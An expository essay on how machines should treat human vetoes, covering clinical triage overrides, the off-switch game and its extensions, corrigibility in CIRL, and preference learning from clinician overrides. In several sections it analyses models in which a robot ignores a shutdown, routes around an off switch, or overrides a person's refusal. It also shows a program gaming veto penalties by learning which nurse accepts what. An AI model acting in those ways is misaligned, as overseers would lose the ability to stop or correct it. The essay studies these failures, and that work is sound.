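# Human vetoes over machine recommendations: information or obstacle?

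## What a veto is and how a machine can model it

A human veto is a person's act of stopping or replacing what a machine has recommended or is about to do. Doctors and engineers usually call it an override. Hospitals, social media companies and armed forces use software whose recommendations a person can refuse. The designers of such a system must decide whether to treat a refusal as a sign that the recommendation was wrong, an obstacle to minimize, or an order to follow whether or not it is right. This choice matters most when the system learns from its own record, because past refusals then shape future recommendations.

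In emergency triage, for example, a nurse assigns each arriving patient an urgency level, in the United States usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The program uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to estimate the probabilities of critical illness (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If the probability of critical illness or surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and may assign a different level.

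Suppose the program recommends level 3 for a man with abdominal pain and unremarkable vital signs, but the nurse sees that he is grey and sweating and enters level 2. Her entry moves him ahead of the people who were waiting, but it is much less clear how, if at all, it should change the program's recommendation for the next man with abdominal pain.

### Sharing the initiative

The triage program is a mixed-initiative system, one in which person and machine can each start, change or stop an action. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz argued for combining two approaches that designers had disagreed over: software agents that act on the user's behalf and better tools for users to act with directly. He listed twelve principles, several of which bear on refusal. Users should be able to start and stop a service easily, and wrong guesses should cause them little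 trouble. The system should recognise natural gestures of rejection and keep learning by observing the user.

The test case was LookOut, a program that read e-mail and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. If the user said "not now" or "go away", an animated assistant nodded and vanished. LookOut's rule for deciding when to act is also a good introduction to decision theory. A *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, here for the user. The *expected value* of an action (or expected utility) is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, then acting has the expected utility

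*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted),

and doing nothing has an expected utility of the same form. Write *G* for what acting gains over inaction when the user wants the service, and *L* for what it loses when the user does not. The two options are then equally good at the threshold

*p\** = *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the program should act only when *p*, the probability that the user wants the interruption, exceeds 75%. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold.

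Horvitz then added the option of asking the person. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a welcome one, so asking is best when the probability that the person wants the action is in a middle range. Inaction is best below that range, and action is best above it. Asking in that range is a simple form of *deference*, in which a machine leaves a decision to a person when it could act itself.

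### Four arrangements

The effect of a refusal depends on who acts first and on what happens if nobody acts. Engineers often describe this with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 and that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens presented in revised form in 2000. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores people. Vetoes are possible at the middle levels. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards the person learns of the action only afterwards, if at all.

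Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), because a system can automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. Critics object that a single scale assumes that more automation always means less human control. Sheridan also remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scale is still good enough for locating a veto.

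| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What the veto consists of | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine waits for approval | Nothing happens | Withholding approval | Level 5 |
| The machine acts unless stopped in time | The action goes ahead | Stopping it before the deadline | Level 6 |
| The machine advises and the person decides | There is no decision yet | Choosing something else | Level 4 |
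| The machine warns and the person dismisses the warning | A pop-up holds up the person's plan; a passive notice does not | Going ahead regardless | The analysis stage |

The default affects what a machine can learn from its users. *Approval* means letting a recommendation stand, whether after thought or by default, and how much thought it implies depends on the arrangement. If the machine waits for approval, the person has to at least click. If it acts unless stopped, an untouched recommendation may mean that the person agreed or that they didn't see it, and the log doesn't record which. The triage program gives advice, and the nurse has to enter a level in any case, so disagreeing takes little more effort than agreeing. With warnings, the roles are reversed. A doctor has already decided to prescribe a drug, the machine recommends against it, and the doctor vetoes that recommendation by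 prescribing the drug anyway.

### What a veto is not

People also correct machines, instruct them and switch them off, and a program that treats these acts as the same will learn the wrong things from them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, distinguish such acts by treating each one as a choice and asking what else the person could have done.

Someone who only vetoes can either let the recommendation go ahead or stop it. A refusal shows at most that this person preferred whatever would follow it, not which answer is right. In a *correction*, the person gives that answer by choosing a replacement from many options. Jeon and colleagues' example is a person who pushes a moving robot into a new position when they could have pushed it anywhere else. The nurse's entry is both a veto and a correction, because the nurse rejected level 3 and also chose level 2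 over levels 1, 4 and 5. A *stated preference*, such as "be more careful with abdominal pain in older patients", applies to many cases but stops nothing by itself. A *shutdown* stops everything, including whatever was going well. Jeon and colleagues model it as a choice between the robot's planned course and the same course cut short, with the robot idle for the rest of the time.

They caution that when nobody has written the options down, the machine has to guess them, and a wrong guess spoils the inference. If a hospital rule requires nurses to assign level 2 to every patient taking a certain drug, the nurse had no choice, and the machine can't learn anything from the refusal about the nurse's judgement of this patient.

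Vetoes also differ from lasting changes to a system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" only for an act whose effect on the system ends with the case or after a set time, and calls a permanent change a "reconfiguration". For example, some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant when cars cut in at a motorway entrance, then forget to switch it back on. A button that briefly suspended the assistant would let them refuse one braking without losing its protection afterwards. Interventions can lead to reconfiguration. If drivers press the button at every entrance, the assistant needs adjusting, and the logged interventions can serve as training examples, perhaps subject to an expert's agreement.

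*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division by role. A radiologist who corrects the machine's report on one patient exercises real-time oversight, while a designer who watches results over many patients and retrains the system exercises systemic oversight. Automatic learning from vetoes merges the two roles, because a radiologist who corrects one report also helps to redesign the program, perhaps without knowing it.

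### Evidence, cost or command

In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that fixes what the machine does in each situation so, for example, the triage program's policy turns a patient's details into a level. A *reward* is a score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise it. When nobody can write down a suitable score, designers may train a *reward model*, a function that scores each action by estimating how much people value it. *Updating a belief* means revising a probability given new evidence. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the earlier probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so they add up to one.

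On this model, the nurse's refusal is evidence about the patient. Suppose the program gave level 3 a probability of 80% and level 2 a probability of 20%, and that nurses choose level 2 for nine in ten patients who belong there and for one in ten who belong at level 3. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for level 2 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for level 3, so the probability of level 2 rises from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The program should now recommend level 2 for this patient and treat similar patients a little differently in future.

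With less reliable nurses, who choose level 2 for six in ten patients who belong there and for four in ten who belong at level 3, the same refusal lifts the probability only to 27%. A program that acted on its own estimate would still put the man at level 3. The veto is therefore only as strong as the program's model of the person makes it. (The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a robot that may let a person switch it off, starts from this view of the veto.)

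Some refusals are hardly evidence that the machine was wrong. Herrmann describes a plant operator who keeps a spare pump ready and ignores a warning to replace the current one, in order to find out whether the prediction is any good. It would be premature for a program to record this refusal as a false alarm, because the operator has not yet concluded that the warning was wrong.

**The veto as cost.** Here a refusal lowers the machine's score. If V(*a*) is the value of recommendation *a* to the patient and *c* is the penalty for a refusal, the program's expected score is

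V(*a*) − *c* × P(veto | *a*),

where the last term is the probability that the nurse refuses *a*. After the nurse's entry, "level 3 for a man like this" scores worse, and the program moves towards level 2. So far the result looks much like learning from evidence. But the score also rises whenever P(veto | *a*) falls for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient, for instance because the program has picked up which nurse is on duty and what that nurse tends to accept.

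*A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* examined a nurse telephone line. In 15,196 calls on which nurses consulted an emergency physician, the physician kept the program's urgency rating in 56%, lowered it in 34% and raised it in 10%. Because all these calls reached a physician, the figures are a poor guide to how often people override such programs in general. Physicians lowered the rating more than three times as often as they raised it, so a program penalized equally for each change would have most to gain by rating doubtful cases as less urgent, even though a missed emergency can do far more harm than a needless trip to hospital.

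A rule can reasonably count the downsides of a recommendation. LookOut's rule includes the nuisance of an unwanted offer because that nuisance is real and falls on the user. A penalty becomes a problem when it applies to the refusal itself, regardless of the harm or error that prompted it.

**The veto as command.** A binding command restricts what the machine may do, but no probability or score has to change. If the nurse says level 2, the man goes to level 2, even if the program gives level 3 a probability of 99%. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in nine Shanghai emergency departments. The nurse could accept, question or override the proposed level and made the final decision, and the program did not revise its rules at the point of care during the study. The drawback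 of a command is that a nurse might have to correct the same misjudgement every day, at least until somebody retrains the program.

Designers can combine the models, as they did in LookOut. It withdrew at once when the user said "go away", factored in the nuisance of an unwanted offer before making one, and kept learning which messages called for the calendar from whether the user soon opened it. A veto can thus be fully binding for the patient at the desk while designers use the record of vetoes for different purposes in training.

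### Three ways a veto could erode

Whether learning from vetoes weakens them is really three questions, and the answers may differ.

A machine that follows Horvitz's rule can lose its reason to defer as it learns. Under the rule, asking is best only while *p* lies in the middle band. Learning tends to push *p* towards 0 or 1, so a program that has learned enough stops asking. This is harmless if the learned probabilities are right, but dangerous if the program is confident and wrong. A binding command holds however certain the machine is, provided that training never rewards the machine for getting round it.

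A program that has learned which proposals nurses refuse will make fewer of them, so later refusals come from a narrower and less typical set of cases and may be less informative. A veto also prevents anyone from observing the outcome of the refused proposal. Once the man with abdominal pain has gone straight in, nobody will find out how he would have fared after a wait at level 3.

To keep vetoing well, people have to notice errors and feel free to act on them. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 162 nurses about psychological safety, here the sense that they could use, question or override the program without fear of blame. Nurses who reported more of it also viewed the program more favourably (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), but the survey did not measure how often they overrode it or whether they were right to. Formal authority to override may not be enough. Levin and colleagues, some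 of whom worked for medical technology companies, studied three American departments where nurses kept full control of the triage level. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 still rose from 23.9% before the program was introduced to 35.4% afterwards. The nurses may have found the advice sound, or the shift may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

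## The veto as evidence: the off-switch game

If a veto is evidence about what a person wants, a machine built to serve that person may have its own reason to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game. The paper responds to an older worry that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it usually can't achieve the goal while switched off. The robot in the game instead aims to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is.

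### The game

The off-switch game has one person, one robot and one possible action, such as booking a hotel. The action's utility to the person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which yields *U*, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

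| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would switch it off | Payoff if the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A veto and a shutdown amount to the same thing here, because the robot has only one thing to do.

The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

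Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

E stands for the expected value, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets an action of utility *U* go ahead.

Suppose first that the person is rational, meaning only that she allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. By Theorem 1 of the paper, Δ is then never negative. It is positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

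The proof splits the expected value of acting at once into *B*, the contribution of good outcomes, and *H*, the size of the contribution of bad ones, so that acting is worth *B* − *H*. Waiting is worth *B*, because the person stops every harmful action and no helpful one. If *B* is larger than *H*, the best alternative to waiting is to act, and waiting improves on it by *H*. If *H* is larger, the best alternative is to switch off, and waiting improves on that by *B*. So Δ is the smaller of *B* and *H*.

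Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information. Someone who maximizes expected utility can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In the game, the person's choice is the evidence, and it reveals whether *U* is positive or negative.

All of this depends on a connection between *U* and what the person does. Suppose the person lets the action go ahead with a fixed probability *q*, whatever its utility. Waiting is then worth *q* × E[*U*], which can't exceed the larger of E[*U*] and 0, so a robot with this model of the person has no reason to keep its off switch working.

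### Booking a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells a worked example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. An assistant program is considering booking an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Based on the program's information, the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60. The average is 10, so booking beats doing nothing.

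The assistant could also ask Alice first. There is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, and in those cases the average utility is 30. In the other 40%, she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. In the notation above, *B* is 18, *H* is 0.4 × 20 = 8, and Δ is 8.

Now let Alice give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether or not she would like the hotel. Asking is then worth

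(1 − *e*) × 18 − *e* × 8 = 18 − 26*e*.

This is more than 10 only if *e* is below 8/26, or about 31%. If Alice errs more often than that, booking without asking has the higher expected value for her. In general, the limit is the smaller of *B* and *H*, divided by their sum. It is 50% when the two are equal and falls towards zero as one becomes much larger than the other in the robot's estimate.

### Different kinds of human error

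A wrong refusal and a wrong approval don't do the same damage. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any belief about *U* and any pattern of human error, and found that five numbers settle the robot's choice. These are the probability that the action is good, its average utility if good, its average utility if bad, and the person's reliability in each of the two cases. (The correct formula is in their proof, as the printed theorem contains a slip.) For the hotel, asking is worth

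18 − 18*x* − 8*y*,

where *x* is the probability that Alice refuses a hotel she would like and *y* the probability that she accepts one she would dislike. If she never refuses wrongly, asking is at least as good as booking at once, however careless her approvals are. At worst she waves through everything that the assistant would have booked anyway. If she never approves wrongly, asking still stops paying once she refuses more than 44% of the hotels she would have liked. The model thus gives a robot that leans towards acting little reason to bypass a rubber stamp and plenty of reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor.

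Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves use a *noisily rational human*, a modelled person who usually picks the better option and errs more often when the stakes are small. The probability that this person lets the action go ahead is

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means noisier choices. Take β = 10 in the hotel example. Alice would then accept a hotel worth −5 to her about 38% of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. Overall she errs in about 14% of cases, and asking is still worth about 16.5. Errors at the same overall rate but unrelated to the stakes would bring it down to about 14.4. How often people err therefore tells a designer less than when they err. A nurse who sometimes quibbles over levels 4 and 5 gives the program more reason to defer than one who errs equally often but at random.

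If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer takes a compact form:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(the person goes against the robot's best guess).

Here π′ measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with *U*. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term offsets that loss and is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices track utility closely.

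As a case against deferring to the human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and a toddler who noticed a problem with the driving would struggle to understand it or respond sensibly. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

A robot with no uncertainty gains nothing by deferring. If the assistant is sure that the hotel is worth exactly 10, and Alice refuses by mistake 5% of the time, asking is worth 9.5 and booking is worth 10. If Alice were perfectly rational, the two options would tie, and only then would deferring be optimal. A robot might become certain by learning, a problem researchers call fully updated deference, or it might start out with information that the person lacks.

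Designers can make a robot too uncertain about what a person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy reading of the person's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

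### Options that people can't compare

Wängberg and colleagues represent an erring human as someone who, with some probability, tries to minimize her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive and object that the robot in that model never learns anything about the person's preferences. The first objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options, any error amounts to some probability of picking the worse one. The second is more serious, because learning what people want is supposed to be the point.

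In their own version, the person first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options. For example, a cook might compare many pairs of risotto recipes that differ in the amount of butter and say which recipe in each pair is better. The robot uses these choices to estimate the cook's utility for every recipe. It then decides whether to replace the cook's usual recipe, keep it, or propose a change and wait for the cook's answer. The cook has *bounded rationality*, meaning limited time, attention or ability to tell options apart, so both the message and the final answer contain noise.

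The earlier result mostly holds. With a rational cook, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. With a noisy cook, deferring is never best for a robot that has no uncertainty, and whether it is best for an uncertain robot depends on how the robot's uncertainty compares with the cook's noise. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 30 noisy choices each and computed the robot's estimate in four ways. Three of the methods kept track of uncertainty, at least roughly, and led to similar decisions. The fourth produced only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and that robot never deferred. This was predictable, because a robot that treats its best estimate as the truth gains nothing by asking, but it is still a useful warning about reward models that output one score with no margin of error.

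Bounded rationality can also mean that the cook can't taste the difference between two recipes. Benavoli and colleagues let the cook answer "either" in that case, and the robot still defers only if it is uncertain. They also considered people who care about several things at once. One hotel may be quieter than another but further from the station, and Alice may have no fixed rate for trading quiet against distance. The theory is less useful here because the robot can't rank some of its own options either.

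Forcing an answer in such cases creates a new problem, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon showed in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). If Alice has to choose between the quiet hotel and the convenient one, she may pick the first on Monday and the second on Thursday. A robot that assumes she always has a preference will treat the reversal as an error. In the hotel formula this raises *e*, which weakens the case for asking her next time, although she made no mistake. Developers commonly train language models on similar forced choices, where people must pick the better of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't choose, and having the machine learn several utilities instead of one. An ordinary veto button doesn't allow this because it offers only two responses.

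### Repeated questions and their cost

The original game ends after one move, and asking the person carries no penalty. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed these assumptions one at a time. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game. In these games, a person and a machine share a utility function that only the person knows. Freedman and Gleave studied *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating it.

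Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. If the game had only one round, the robot could do no better than comply. With 99 rounds left, it can expect more utility by staying on, skipping a turn and proposing the second action. The refusal was good evidence about the first action but little about the second, so a robot that treats it purely as evidence drops the first action and ignores the shutdown.

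To fix this, Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot running. If the person says "shut down" when "wait" was available, the robot can infer that none of its other actions are worth trying either. This works only if people use the two replies as the designers intended.

Longer games also make human error more likely, because a plan with many steps is hard to judge. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask many more questions. People would soon get rid of a household robot like the one Freedman and Gleave describe, which asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion.

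Suppose the time and annoyance of a question in the hotel example reduce its value to Alice by *c*, so that asking is worth 18 − 26*e* − *c*. If *c* = 3, the error rate above which the assistant shouldn't ask falls from 31% to 19%. If *c* is above 8, the assistant shouldn't ask even if Alice never errs. Horvitz built the same trade-off into LookOut. Benavoli and colleagues found that a robot with no uncertainty is indifferent between acting alone and deferring to a perfectly rational person, but never defers if there is any penalty for communicating. They conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalize the machine for asking.

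Freedman and Gleave themselves think these failures look fairly mild. A robot that skips a turn has at least dropped the action the person rejected, and one that sometimes acts without asking may still stop when told to. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. One commenter on their post doubted that small steps are safe to approve. If the steps were single bits sent over an internet connection, a person could approve every one without knowing what they added up to. The same commenter thought human error was mostly harmless if the robot knew exactly how the person erred, and that the real danger was a robot with a wrong model.

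### Errors in the robot's goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of that danger. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the person's values that only the person knows. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot's formula gives the risky action a value of 2 or 54.

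The faulty robot is still uncertain about the person's values and learns from what the person tells it. But the risky action scores higher than the safe one whichever possibility the robot comes to believe, so an order to shut down doesn't change what it does. In 5% of games this results in a loss of 50, which is enough to make the average payoff negative whatever orders the person gives.

The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it measures the value of waiting by the robot's own beliefs and assumes that the robot's possible utility functions include the right one. Carey points out that an off switch exists for cases where other precautions have failed, such as a programming error.

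Carey's partial remedy is to treat shutdown as a command. If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop when told, the person can order the safe action first and then a shutdown if the robot disobeys. A sound robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can press the button, it will, and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes sound robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot even slightly better off.

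In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that robots should sometimes disobey. They proved that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they want can do better for them than one that follows every order literally. Full obedience is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who has switched to manual driving by accident. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being about whether not deferring is a feature or a bug.

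The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Milli and colleagues' proof also assumes a correct model. They also tested incorrect models, and found that the robot obeyed less than it should have when its model left out something the person cared about, and more when the model included irrelevant considerations. They therefore recommend models that include too much rather than too little, and robots that err on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a warning sign. A robot that picks whichever values best explain the person's orders should almost always follow the first order it receives, so if it is inclined not to, its model is probably missing something. Carey replies that each such check catches only certain kinds of mistake, and the robot remains incorrigible with respect to the rest.

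### Why deference is not guaranteed

Neth reached a similar conclusion without assuming a programming error. The first of his two arguments is that some machines may not value learning. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to look at evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow that it might update wrongly. Designers may have reason to depart from expected utility, since Neth points out that many people give extra weight to bad outcomes and might want their machines to do the same.

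His second argument needs only a small change to the hotel example. The utility to Alice now lies between −10 and 90, with every value again equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. The benefit of asking is only 0.5, so it disappears if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Her answer might be wrong because she misspeaks, the program mishears her, or she says what she thinks she ought to want.

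The assistant in this example still has a reason to listen. If the error rate is 2%, a refusal from Alice lowers the expected utility of booking from 40 to a little under 3. That is still more than 0, so an assistant free to override her would take her refusal into account and book the hotel anyway. The value of information is a reason to treat her veto as evidence that can be outweighed, but it gives the assistant no reason to defer, which would mean letting her answer settle the matter.

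The assistant may be right to go ahead, since Alice loses very little on average when it doesn't ask, provided its probabilities are sound. Neth accepts this for a robot with reasonable initial beliefs, but he notes that the game was supposed to spare designers the task of specifying human preferences correctly. They may be no better off if they must instead correctly specify the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences. He borrows another of Russell's examples, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. The machine won't ask people first if it is confident enough that they would approve and doubtful enough about their answers.

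A partial reply is that the case for asking depends on how bad the bad outcomes are as well as how likely they are. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that its plan is worth 40 but gives a 1% probability to a disaster worth −1,000. Then *B* is 39.6 and *H* is 10, and asking is better than acting as long as people err less than about 20% of the time. This robot is more confident than Neth's hotel assistant but has a much stronger reason to defer. In the sky example, the machine would have enough reason to ask if it gave a small probability to people hating the result very much, provided that they could be relied on to say so. But somebody has to make sure that the machine considers the disaster at all and doesn't give it far too low a probability. *Human Control* (2023) lists inaccurate initial beliefs, along with human irrationality, among the conditions in which such machines may ignore instructions.

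## What a single veto tells the machine

In the off-switch game, waiting for a person's answer is useful only if the answer depends on how good the action is. The same dependence determines how much a machine can learn from a veto. Suppose that 10% of a program's recommendations are bad, and that a reviewer vetoes 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. Of every 1,000 recommendations, she vetoes 80 of the 100 bad ones and 45 of the 900 good ones. So 80 of her 125 vetoes fall on bad recommendations, and a veto raises the probability that a recommendation is bad from 10% to 64%. She approves the other 875, of which 20 are bad, so an approval lowers the probability to 2.3%.

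Suppose a reviewer vetoes 80% of bad recommendations and 5% of good ones. By Bayes' rule, her veto multiplies the odds that a recommendation is bad by the ratio of these rates, which is 16, so odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9. If a reviewer vetoes at random, the ratio is 1, and neither her vetoes nor her approvals change the odds. This includes a reviewer who approves 95% of recommendations without reading any of them, even though her record looks like strong support for the program.

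The starting odds also matter. If only 1% of recommendations are bad, the same careful reviewer's veto raises the probability that a recommendation is bad to 14%. In the original example, an independent veto from a second reviewer with the same rates would raise that probability from 64% to about 97%. If the second reviewer merely copies the first, the extra veto adds no information.

### From refusals to scores

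This calculation requires somebody to know how often the reviewer is right, and usually nobody does. Preference learning starts from the choices alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun describe its standard tool, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which developers also use for language models. The model gives each option *a* a score *r*(*a*) and assumes that

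P(*a* chosen over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from choices. If doctors reject a drug and refer the patient to a specialist in 88% of similar cases, the model scores referral 2 points above the drug. With many options, the algorithm adjusts all the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each veto lowers the score of the refused recommendation and raises the score of whatever replaced it. Less expected vetoes change the scores more. A veto to which the model assigned a 5% probability moves them nearly ten times as much as one to which it assigned 90%.

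Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. A veto therefore doesn't show that the recommendation was bad in itself, because both options may have been good, or both harmful.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same idea to any human choice, including a shutdown. The probability that a person stops the robot instead of letting it carry on is then

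P(off) = exp(β × *r*(stopped)) / [exp(β × *r*(stopped)) + exp(β × *r*(continued))].

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (In the off-switch game the same letter stood for noise, so a large value meant a less reliable person.) If β is 0, the person chooses at random and the robot should learn nothing from the shutdown. If β is very large, the robot can treat the shutdown as near proof that stopping was better. Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula as the one that adds no further assumptions when a designer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best ones on average.

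The kinds of feedback a person doesn't use can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was best. A robot that considered the corrections the person could have made became more confident that lava was bad. But this inference did harm when the person chose at random between correcting the robot and switching it off.

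Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. In their example, a shopper who doesn't notice the cheap peanuts buys expensive ones in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations, such mistakes often did no damage, and the median loss was zero. The largest losses came when the robot wrongly included the best option among the person's options and left out others the person did have. In the most extreme cases, a robot can infer the opposite of the person's true preferences.

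### Five reasons for an override

A medical program can make the shopper mistake with a clinician. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 67-year-old patient with heart failure for whom a program recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that cuts the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it alone, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another early-career clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. Two of the three clinicians accept the recommendation, but only the internist's decision is good evidence about the drug.

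Singh and colleagues, who developed their framework during a live medical deployment, treat overrides as the most valuable data such a deployment collects, whereas hospitals usually treat them as failures to reduce. They want the data to include the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's identity and response, the action taken, how the organization is paid and, later, the patient's outcome.

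The clinician can accept, modify or reject a recommendation. If the clinician thought about the choice, accepting means they preferred the recommendation to what they would have done by default. A rejection gives a complete comparison only if the program also records what the clinician did instead. Singh and colleagues consider a modification the most informative response. If a doctor prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose, the program can infer that the lower dose was better, that its proposal was nearly right, and which way to adjust it.

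They then sort overrides by cause, because the same click can call for quite different changes to the program.

| Cause | Example | What the program should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the clinician knows something the program doesn't | The patient admits to not taking medication, which isn't in the chart | Its description of the patient |
| Judgement: both have the same information and the clinician disagrees | An experienced internist rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The reward model |
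| Workflow: the clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | There is no time to counsel the patient, so it waits until next week | Neither model; the override is left out |
| Protocol: a local rule takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off | Its description of the organization |
| Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug and refers the patient | The capability model, and perhaps the support it offers |

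Clinicians don't usually state the cause, so the program has to estimate it. It can use what the clinician did instead, the clinician's earlier overrides, how skilled colleagues responded to similar cases, and any reason the clinician selected from a short menu. A clinician who refuses every recommendation to start a certain kind of drug is probably not confident using it, whereas a single unexpected refusal is more likely to reflect something about the patient. Singh and colleagues recommend assigning probabilities to the five causes, since many overrides won't clearly belong to just one.

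Their reward model also accounts for how clinics are paid. A clinic that charges for each service earns money from a referral, while one paid for controlling a patient's condition has reason to start treatment promptly. Including payment in the model can stop a program from treating a financially motivated choice as a medical opinion. But Singh and colleagues define the true value of an action to include its economic context as well as its clinical value, so a program could learn, correctly by this definition, that referral is best wherever it is profitable. They accept that their method needs payment arrangements that reward good outcomes.

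### Weighting by capability

Singh and colleagues put the clinician's skill into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the program recommends *a* and the clinician could do *b* instead, then

P(*b* chosen over *a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(κ) × [*R*(*b*) − *R*(*a*)])), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

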